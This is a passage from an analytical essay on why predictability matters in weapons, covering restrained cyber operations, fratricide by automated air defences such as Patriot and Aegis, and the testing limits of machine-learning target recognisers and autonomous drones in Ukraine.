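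A senior officer told Markoff and Shanker that the armed forces were "self-deterred" because they had not worked out how to deal with indirect effects. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, similarly warned that small details of a computer's configuration can change the outcome of an attack and that knock-on effects are often unpredictable. John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate School thought policymakers worried far too much about collateral damage from code and not enough about damage from conventional weapons. If the alternative to a cyberattack is a bomb, holding back the code may increase the harm to civilians. Johansmeyer also thinks governments are too cautious. He counts 24 major cyber catastrophes since 1998, of which only three were offensive operations that cost $800 million or more.

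Britain has made predictability part of its published doctrine. The National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) says that the force's operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated, and that responsible operations need "predictable and controllable" capabilities. The force, created in 2020, combines staff from the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Its planners study the target's systems beforehand, and an operation must pass several stages of approval that weigh its risks against its benefits. The Record notes that Britain contrasts this approach with "reckless" attacks such as NotPetya.

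The doctrine shows that a government can want predictability for practical as well as legal reasons. The force says that acting responsibly makes it more effective, and that it often achieves more by degrading an opponent's systems over time than by disabling them. But it generally does not acknowledge its operations, so outsiders cannot check whether it follows these principles. It also admits that the effect of a covert operation is often very hard to measure, even afterwards.

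### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Many of Russia's later attacks have been more confined than NotPetya, as we would expect if Russia had learned from it to build in limits. Western intelligence agencies link Sandworm, the group blamed for NotPetya, to Russian military intelligence. *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an attack in which another Russian group broke into a single company in July 2025 and apparently passed its access to Sandworm, which destroyed data there two months later. *Oil shipments, drone makers, and a poisoned code library targeted* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Sandworm stepped up its destructive attacks in Ukraine that winter, using new data-wiping programs.

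On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. According to The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026), Poland's computer emergency team found that the attackers aimed only to destroy. They had broken into the networks beforehand, as early as March at the heating plant, and placed data-wiping programs there. The team says the main program corrupts and deletes files, and does not mention any ability to spread by itself. The attack ruined some equipment, but nobody lost power or heat.

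Private security companies suspected Sandworm or a related group. The Polish team blamed a unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Britain and the European Union agreed in July 2026, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026). If they are right, the Polish attack provides little evidence of what Sandworm learned.

The order of events also makes learning a doubtful explanation. The Hacker News' *New DynoWiper Malware Used in Attempted Sandworm Attack on Polish Power Sector* (2026) reports that Sandworm attacked a chosen part of Ukraine's power grid in December 2015, cutting power to about 230,000 people for four to six hours. NotPetya came later and was much less confined. On the American side, fast16 and Stuxnet had narrow targets years before NotPetya showed what could go wrong. Attackers may choose a worm when they want to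 hit many organisations at once or cannot reach a target directly, and place code by hand when they already have access.

States still use worms. Infosecurity Magazine's *FSB Group Gamaredon Hides Worm in Windows Data Streams* describes one that the FSB's hackers were using in Ukraine in 2026 to steal documents and keep access to networks. It spreads through memory sticks and shared drives, using Ukrainian file names to tempt people into opening the files. A copy that reached a Russian computer by accident would be a nuisance, but it would destroy the owner's data only if its operators sent it further code to do so.

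Criminals can also build in limits. *'CanisterWorm' Springs Wiper Attack Targeting Iran* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a gang known for extortion released a worm that wiped computers set to Iran's time zone or to Farsi. The worm's makers could predict fairly well which computers it would wipe, but the rule could not distinguish an Iranian army computer from one in a hospital, or exclude an Iranian exile's laptop set to Farsi.

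## Automated air defences and their accidents

Since about 1980, armed forces have used air defences that can fire without a human decision. These systems often operate where many friendly aircraft are flying, so a targeting error can easily cause fratricide. If armed forces avoid weapons that endanger their own people, they should have been especially wary of these systems.

### Why armed forces accepted automatic fire

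The Phalanx gun is a ship's last defence against missiles. Its radar measures the speed and course of approaching objects and calculates whether they could hit the ship. In automatic mode, the gun then fires at any that could, while the radar tracks both the target and the bullets to correct the aim. Many antiship missiles fly at nearly the speed of sound and cross the last two kilometres in about seven seconds, which leaves a crew hardly any time to discuss a target.

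Aegis, which the US Navy introduced in 1983, links a warship's radar to long-range missiles. In most of its settings, a person must act before the ship fires a missile. In the most automatic setting, the ship fires at anything that fits criteria the crew entered beforehand, unless someone stops it.

The US Army's Patriot batteries also have two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator intervenes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, thinks the mode suited Safeguard but not the crowded lower airspace where Patriot operates. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the army told crews not to use the automatic mode. It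 began using the mode in the Gulf War of 1991, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to control each step.

Speed was the main reason for accepting automatic fire, but the targets and setting also made it easier to accept. On radar, few other things look like a missile diving at a ship. Sauer adds that these defences sit on ships or trailers, fire at objects and work within tight limits. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons exempts them from its special approval process if an operator supervises them.

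Even short-range guns have hit friendly ships, and the US Navy kept its Phalanx gun after two such accidents. In a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on the USS *El Paso* shot down a target drone, then fired again at the falling wreckage and killed an officer on another American ship. In 1991, the frigate *Jarrett*'s Phalanx fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

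### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were used to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the aircraft's flight path fitted the Patriot computer's profile of an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent a coded radio query (identification friend or foe, or IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically. They received no answer, so they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

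The Tornado's encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could also have checked for an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay to its headquarters and a poor picture of nearby air traffic. The British board of inquiry also thought the computer's profile for identifying anti-radiation missiles was far too broad, because it covered missiles from all over the world.

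According to the British board, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The board believed the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, but the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The American inquiry, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF and found no negligence by the crew.

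After this accident, commanders left Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April this precaution failed:

1. Radar interference created a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile.
2. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare.
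3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist and apparently found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had said avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns.

This sequence of events comes from Hawley's account. The official summary, as described in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, says that the batteries mistook White's aircraft for a missile but does not explain why. An army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and doubted that the crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft.

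The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. But two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were fratricides, and one of these destroyed the Tornado, the only aircraft the Royal Air Force lost in the war. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions, so Patriot shot down about one flight in 20,000. The board estimated that the 60 or so batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would put the error rate at around one in a million. A test of a few thousand encounters would probably have missed a fault that rare.

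### What changed afterwards

The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded by forbidding batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, but commanders could not have known that when they accepted some danger from Iraqi missiles to avoid another fratricide. This restraint fits the predictability argument, although it only limited how the force used Patriot, and the army kept the weapon.

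The Defense Science Board called for more control by operators and for improvements to identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, which had already performed badly in many exercises. The army added checks to the chain of command, changed the software and taught crews to question the computer's identifications. In Britain, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

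These changes did not solve the problem. Hawley found that, in a 2006 test of the new software, conditions like those of 2003 still led to simulated fratricides far too often. In 2017 he reported that such incidents still happened in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script, and that crews' training was not much longer than before.

The army could have foreseen this kind of accident. Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and there had been reports of near misses in the Gulf War. But the army regarded Patriot as a triumph after that war, and then cut crews' training. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army admitted that some of the skills operators needed to keep track of other air traffic "have atrophied". The army's overconfidence fits the pattern Horowitz describes among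 early users of a technology.

### The *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and the captain authorised the firing of two missiles about seven minutes after it took off.

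The navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the ship's recorded data. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian IFF code. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code, probably picked up from another aircraft at the airport. The inquiry blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to misinterpret the data as signs of one.

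The crew that shot down the Tornado believed a computer that was wrong. On the *Vincennes*, the crew misread correct data, so a fully automatic system with suitable rules might have spared the airliner. Aegis made the data harder to interpret, though, by showing altitude as a number that operators had to compare over time. Some later analysts also suspect that the computer had given the airliner's original track number to a distant American aircraft that really was descending. The navy later improved displays and training, paid for research on decisions under stress, and continued installing Aegis in new ships.

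A more recent accident combined faulty equipment with human error. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile passed just behind another F/A-18. The navy published its investigation in December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's crew mistook the first jet for a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking the strike group. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working, and the watch crew did not know it. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also been failing for weeks.

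People decided to fire, and the investigators concluded that the captain was wrong to do so on the information available. According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, the crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but almost five minutes passed without the strike group's watch officer ordering the ship to hold fire. The navy removed the captain, started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, some of which also affected other ships.

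In the largest recent case, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American fighters on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites reports of preliminary findings that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired all three missiles, so the incident may not have involved an automated defence.

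### Torpedoes that turned back

Submarine crews faced a similar danger long before computers. In 1944 two American submarines, the *Tullibee* and the *Tang*, sank after their own torpedoes circled back and hit them. One man survived from the *Tullibee* and nine from the *Tang*. Both torpedoes were supposed to run straight, not home in on a target, and their steering evidently failed.

A torpedo that homes on propeller noise can home on the submarine that fired it. The German navy's acoustic torpedo of 1943 began homing only after it had travelled about 400 metres, and crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing. Historians have suspected that such torpedoes sank one or two German submarines, but the evidence is weak. Many later torpedoes shut down if they turn too far back towards their starting point, and the crew can steer some of them through a trailing wire.

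Navies had no good substitute for the torpedo, so they kept it and made it safer. The fault was also easy to guard against, because a torpedo that has turned around is almost certainly malfunctioning and a simple device can detect the turn. There is no equally simple way to detect that a Patriot battery has mistaken a Tornado aircraft for a missile.

### The damage before someone intervenes

Scharre compares weapons by their damage potential, the harm a faulty one could do before a person stops it. This depends on the harm from each attack, the speed of the attacks, the ammunition, the area within reach and the time people need to react. Leaving area aside, the relationship can be written as

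*D* = *n* × *k* × min(*at*, *m*)

where *n* is the number of weapons with the same fault, *k* the harm from each wrong attack, *a* the number of wrong attacks per hour, *t* the hours until someone stops them, and *m* the number of shots each weapon carries.

Scharre applies the idea to four weapons that attack radars. All four could use the same sensor and software.

| Weapon | Who or what selects the target | Time in the air | Wrong attacks before a person can intervene |
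|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The person who fires it | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy missile | The missile | More than 2.5 hours | One per missile launched |
| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | A remote operator | Hours | One |
| Autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

Suppose that 20 autonomous drones carry eight missiles each and share a fault that causes each one to attack a friendly radar every ten minutes. If their operators need an hour to stop them, the drones make 120 wrong attacks. If a person had to approve each attack, the operators might stop after the first few. Scharre argues that different people make different mistakes, whereas identical software can repeat the same mistake across a whole force. He thinks that a Patriot with nobody able to stop it could have shot down many more aircraft in 2003.

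Human approval does not always provide this pause. The crew of the *Gettysburg* fired at a second friendly jet within about a minute of the first and also targeted a third. An operator who has the same false information as the computer may approve the same error again. Scharre prefers to combine automatic and human checks, as in the American C-RAM gun, which protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. The gun automatically blocks fire near friendly aircraft, and a person must also confirm each target. This works less well in a mass attack, when waiting for confirmation could let missiles through.

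### Normal accidents and high reliability

Better management can make such systems safer, but researchers disagree about how much. Charles Perrow, the sociologist whose advice Scharre follows, argued that serious accidents, which he called "normal accidents", are inevitable in some systems. In these systems, the parts interact in ways nobody anticipated, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complicated.

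High-reliability theory began with researchers at Berkeley in the 1980s, who studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. Their examples include air traffic control and aircraft carriers' flight decks. They credit constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of treating small faults as warnings. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested this theory and Perrow's against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found so many near misses that he sided mostly with Perrow, although the lack of an accidental nuclear war seemed to favour high-reliability theory.

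White's death is the best evidence for Perrow among these cases. The standby order was a safety measure, but because the system was in automatic mode, an order to prepare became an order to fire. The Tornado case gives Perrow less clear support, because several failures had to coincide, but the army already knew that IFF was unreliable and could have loaded the missing codes. Hawley calls the Patriot fratricides normal accidents, but also says the batteries fell short of high-reliability standards. He thinks specialists can predict what kinds of error will happen but not when, so an organisation that listened to them could at least make the errors rarer. The circling torpedoes can be explained without either theory, since a single part failed and a simple device could guard against it.

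The *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* accidents fit high-reliability theory better, because training and working habits contributed heavily to both. The *Gettysburg*'s investigators considered the shootdown entirely avoidable. The ship had sailed with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and nobody had properly reported the failing equipment to senior officers. But the accident also shows a limit of the theory. Aircraft carriers are one of its standard examples of a safe organisation, yet the good habits of the carrier's crew could not protect its returning jets from a cruiser whose crew did not know they were there.

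## Why learning systems are harder to predict

The engineers who programmed the Phalanx gun and the Patriot battery wrote rules for identifying a threat by features such as its speed and course. Such rules can be too broad, as Patriot's profile of an anti-radiation missile was in 2003, but an engineer can read them and find the fault. A learning system instead gets its behaviour from training on data. Armed forces want such systems because nobody knows how to write a rule that picks out a half-hidden tank in a photograph.

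### How a trained recogniser works

To build a target recogniser, developers collect thousands of pictures and label each with the type of vehicle it contains. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, guesses the labels. After each batch of guesses, the training program changes the numbers slightly to reduce the errors, repeating this until most guesses are right. The finished numbers amount to a rule that no person chose and nobody can simply read. The developers know mainly how well it works on the pictures they have tried.

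A learning system may learn a different rule from the one its designers wanted. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on MSTAR, a standard set of radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle that the American armed forces released in the 1990s. The network identified 99.1 per cent of the test vehicles correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every picture, including the vehicle, and retrained the network on the thin frame of ground that was left. It still identified 73.3 per cent correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The network had used some difference in the ground between one type of vehicle and the next. Researchers had warned of this problem in 2004, but MSTAR remained the main benchmark in the field.

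### Technical and operational predictability

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguished two kinds of predictability and separated both from understandability:

- Technical predictability: how consistently a system performs its task as well as it did in testing.
- Operational predictability: how far users can anticipate the system's individual actions on a mission.
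- Understandability: how far a particular person can grasp why the system does what it does.

Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. Even if it works perfectly, the people who send it in cannot know which way it will turn, because they do not know the tunnels. The drone is technically predictable but operationally unpredictable. The same is true of the Harpy missile. A trained recogniser can be both technically and operationally unpredictable, because its performance may also change with its surroundings.

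*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* attributes the unpredictable behaviour of trained targeting systems in combat to their opacity. But people can sometimes predict what they do not understand. For example, a dog handler may reliably predict when a dog will find explosives without knowing how its nose works.

### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

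Trained recognisers work best on data that resemble their training data. When the data differ, engineers call it a distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ.

Shaya measured such a shift with a newer set of radar pictures, which shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), by the researchers who built the set, argued that near-perfect scores under MSTAR's ideal conditions did not show that the problem was solved. Shaya trained a network on pictures taken on sandstone and bare soil. It was right on 96.8 per cent of other pictures from those scenes, but on only 22.8 per cent of pictures taken among factories, city streets and trees. Blanking out the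 background in both training and testing raised the second figure to 30.8 per cent, so the background had misled the network, but most of the loss had some other cause.

Accuracy also depended on the angle from which the radar looked down. It averaged 57 per cent when the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees away, and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. In another test, the network had trained on 30 vehicle types at the test angle and on the other ten only at an angle 45 degrees away. It recognised those ten types in 9 per cent of their pictures and misidentified them as one of the 30 in 89.5 per cent. It had no option to label a vehicle "unknown". A weapon with the same weakness might mistake an ally's truck for an enemy's.

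Vehicle detectors that use infrared pictures can also do worse on unfamiliar ones. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) scored a detector for drones from 0 to 100, based on missed vehicles, false alarms and how accurately it outlined what it found. It scored 63.3 on familiar sets of pictures, 50.8 on a similar set it had not seen, and 25.6 on an unseen set filmed from much lower. Because some sets are harder than others, the fairest comparison is with the same detector after training on real infrared pictures from the new sets. It then scored 67.5 and 52.3, so unfamiliarity had lowered its score by about 17 points on the first new set and 27 on the second.

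An army can recover much of this loss with pictures from the place where it will fight, but it may not have them before a war. Large, representative sets of military pictures are often too expensive or impossible to collect, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026). Developers can add computer-generated pictures, but these differ from real ones in ways that cause their own errors.

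Civilian pictures are a poor substitute for military data in training a detector. For *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues tested civilian detectors on unpublished footage from France and Norway of people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks. All scored below 30 out of 100, even on the more lenient of two measures. On the stricter measure, none scored above 10 for small objects seen from the air. Some of the lost points would hardly matter in combat, since a detector lost credit if it outlined a tank without its gun barrel. Liezenga and colleagues still concluded that training on military data is crucial.

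The type of error determines who is harmed. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) reports that simulated snow lowered drone detectors' scores by 8 to 12 points, mostly through missed drones rather than false alarms. In the decision rule, misses lower *p*, the chance of the intended benefit, while misidentification raises *q* or *r*, the chances of harming friendly forces or civilians.

A change in the mix of vehicles can make a target recogniser more dangerous even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of tanks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. On a test range with equal numbers of each, only about one alarm in a hundred is false. In a town where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones for every 10,000 vehicles.

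The user may not notice any of this. In a war there is often nobody to check a detector's answers, so a force may have to estimate accuracy from the answers themselves. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that common ways of doing this overestimate accuracy when conditions shift. A force misled this way would see no selfish reason to hold the weapon back.

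### Deception, updates and interaction

Unlike bad weather, an enemy looks for the conditions in which a recogniser fails. According to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), earlier research has shown that specially designed patterns on clothing, vehicles or equipment can make detectors much less effective. Older weapons can be deceived too, as when the *Jarrett*'s Phalanx fired at a cloud of metal strips. But engineers who wrote a rule know which signals it uses and can work out which decoys might fool it. An enemy who captures a trained recogniser can test disguises against it until one works, and may then know its weaknesses better than its owner does.

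The owner can respond by retraining the recogniser, but this may change its answers in cases it used to get right. Liezenga and colleagues retrained their detectors on civilian drone footage to improve detection from the air. One detector's score rose from 13.3 to 18.8 on aerial footage but fell from 26.7 to 10.6 on ground footage. But when Eker and colleagues added real infrared pictures from the new sets, the detector's score on the old sets rose slightly. Developers cannot tell which will happen without repeating the old tests. If a weapon keeps learning after release, nobody may have tested the version that attacks.

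Several systems together can also produce an error that none would make alone. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) warns that hidden interactions, especially in swarms, can create feedback loops. For example, two drones that share reports could reinforce an error even if both work as designed. One mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher, with low confidence. The other sees the same vague shape, counts the first drone's report as supporting evidence and sends back a more confident report, which the first drone then counts as confirmation. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten drones form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting larger groups.

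### What a clean test can show

Suppose that a weapon fails with probability *p* each time, where *p* no longer has its meaning in the decision rule. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

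*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 per cent.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

After 300 trials without a failure, a force can conclude only that the weapon probably fails less than 1 per cent of the time. The last row is roughly the error rate that the Defense Science Board estimated for Patriot in 2003. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the force would need about 470 trials, rather than 300, to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. An armed force is unlikely to fire 30,000 expensive missiles in tests. It could run that many simulations, but it would also have to show that the simulator resembles real combat.

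The same condition applies to real trials. Shaya's network made errors in 3.2 per cent of roughly 2,000 held-out pictures from the familiar scenes. By ordinary sampling theory, its true error rate in those scenes was almost certainly below about 4 per cent. Its error rate in the new scenes was 77 per cent. Testing thousands more pictures from the familiar scenes would have made the first estimate more precise, but it would not have revealed the higher error rate in the new ones.

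Engineers can learn more from each test of a mechanical weapon than from each test of a learning system. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) observes that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, while AI failures can depend on context and are hard to anticipate. If a fuze works in both severe cold and severe heat, it will probably work on a mild day. Shaya found that covering both sides of a condition helped a network much less. A network trained on pictures taken at 30 degrees scored 71.0 per cent at 45 degrees, and one trained on the same number of pictures split between 30 and 60 degrees scored 71.3 per cent.

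### When every copy has the same fault

Suppose a force launches 1,000 drones, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, about ten will fail, and the number will nearly always be between 3 and 20. The force can launch a few extra drones to make up for the failures, much as a gunner allows for dud shells.

But the drones may all run the same software. A flaw in it might appear in only 1 per cent of operations, perhaps when fresh snow covers the ground, but make every drone fail when it does. The average is still ten failures per operation, but no drones fail in 99 operations out of 100, and all 1,000 fail in the other.

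Real cases will often lie somewhere between these extremes. If *c* is the correlation between the failures of any two drones, the standard deviation of the number of failures, which measures how far it typically strays from the average, is

√( *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*c*] )

where *n* is now the number of drones.

| Correlation between failures | Average number of failures | Standard deviation |
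|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (all or none) | 10 | 99 |

Even a weak correlation makes the outcome ten times as variable and makes tests less informative. Flying 300 identical drones on one sunny afternoon does not test how they perform in snow. If all the drones succeed or fail together, the afternoon counts as only one trial. Showing that a shared flaw appears in less than 1 per cent of operations would then take 300 separate occasions that cover the conditions of war.

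Buying software from several makers should help, but perhaps less than it seems, because networks trained on the same pictures may have the same weakness. Shaya repeated the tests with a second network of a different design, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar pictures instead of ordinary photographs. It relied on the background even more than the first network and was right only 16.8 per cent of the time in the new scenes.

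The harm also depends on how the drones fail. If they all crash harmlessly, the force is undefended for a day. If they all attack the wrong vehicles, the force could suffer a disaster that no commander would accept in exchange for 99 good days, even though the average number of failures is no higher than if the drones failed independently.

### Soldiers, averages and limits

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, answers Holland Michel's tunnel example by pointing out that nobody could say exactly what a human patrol would do in the tunnels either. Wood's main concern is whether users can predict what a system will do in a given situation. Operators who train closely with one system can learn to do this from experience, even if they cannot explain how it works.

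Wood also doubts that built-in explanations would help operators much in combat. In one example, an image classifier marked nearly the same parts of a photograph of a dog as evidence for a husky and as evidence for a flute.

Wood is right that a user can manage without an explanation, but experience also has limits. An operator who had watched Shaya's network identify vehicles correctly on bare soil would have had little reason to suspect it would fail in a city. As Scharre argued, identical drones are also more likely than soldiers to make the same mistake.

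A good average success rate may well be enough for a force that uses thousands of cheap drones against a clearly military area, provided that failures are independent and mostly harmless. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues, however, that predictability should come before performance. A simple example shows why a commander might agree. Weapon A succeeds on 80 per cent of missions, with no warning of when it will fail. Weapon B succeeds on only 70 per cent, but its users can identify the other 30 per cent beforehand and use an older weapon for those, which works half the time. Together, B and the older weapon succeed on 85 per cent of missions.

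Limiting where and how a weapon operates can make it safer even if its workings are opaque. Spazian and colleagues thought in 2021 that weapons that carry out every step of a mission autonomously were probably not feasible, lawful or militarily desirable, but that limited autonomy for certain tasks and conditions could be feasible and lawful. A speaker quoted in *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) similarly held that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour. The speaker also asked what "predictability" would require, and doubted that focusing on it would prevent awful outcomes.

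Limits on time and place are easier to enforce than limits on target type because they do not depend on the target recogniser. A timer can end an attack after twenty minutes, and a navigation system can keep a drone inside a set area unless the enemy jams or deceives it. But if commanders allow a drone to attack only tanks, the recogniser usually determines what counts as a tank, so the limit fails whenever it mistakes something else for one. A simpler sensor that checks the target's size or heat would provide some independent protection.

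Shaya also suggests that the system could refer a radar picture to a human analyst when no training picture of a candidate vehicle was taken from a close enough angle. This is possible because the radar's operators know its viewing angle. The safeguard works only while the system can reach the analyst, so jamming would defeat it. Tight limits on area and time also make a weapon less useful, because the user must already know roughly where the enemy is.

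### Unpredictability as an advantage

Some writers see benefits in unpredictability. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* discusses the Hunter 2-S, a swarm of drones that coordinate with each other. It argues that unpredictable behaviour by individual drones can make the swarm more reliable, because the swarm is then harder to defend against. This is a version of Jones's objection that competition rewards unpredictability.

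But a force can be unpredictable to the enemy and still predictable to its own side, as with the missile that weaves at random. Suppose a swarm can take either of two routes and the enemy can guard only one. If the swarm always takes the same route, the enemy will learn to stop it every time. If the attackers choose the route by tossing a coin before each mission, the enemy will stop it about half the time. The attackers can predict that rate, and they know which route the swarm will take because they can see the result of the toss before launch.

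A swarm that adapts during an attack is harder to predict because its users cannot inspect its plan beforehand. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, apply the term "predictability" to correct as well as incorrect outcomes, so a successful manoeuvre that nobody expected still counts as unpredictable. Users may accept such surprises if they can foresee the results that matter to them, such as which targets the swarm may attack, when it will stop and roughly how often it will succeed.

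The advantage therefore comes mostly from freedom in how a weapon moves, which gives little reason to allow it the same freedom in what it attacks. Wood mentions trials in which AI pilots outperformed humans in several aspects of air combat. Their manoeuvres were opaque, but there are few chances to hit the wrong target in a dogfight. There are many more when a swarm searches a town for vehicles, and its users gain nothing if they cannot foresee whether it will mistake a bus for an armoured carrier.

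## Drones that find their own targets in Ukraine

Under the decision rule, jamming can lead an armed force to choose a less predictable weapon by making its remotely piloted drones less effective. Both armies in Ukraine face this problem every day because each heavily jams the other's radio links. Drones account for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister quoted by Thomas (2026) in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. Ukraine also has a strong motive to automate more of the fighting. Its leaders hope that drones can make up for a shortage of soldiers and for Russia's stronger artillery, according to OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw.

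### How jamming cuts the link

The most common armed drone in the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies into the target while watching video from its camera. The pilot's commands and the video usually travel by radio. A jammer drowns them out by broadcasting a stronger signal on the same frequencies, and the drone often crashes.

In March 2025 the Washington think tank CSIS published *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, for which Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She describes small Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, so a drone loses its link to its operator just as it closes in, and larger ones that cover wide areas. Ukrainian jammers also frequently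 disrupt Ukrainian drones, and hills and buildings can block the signal.

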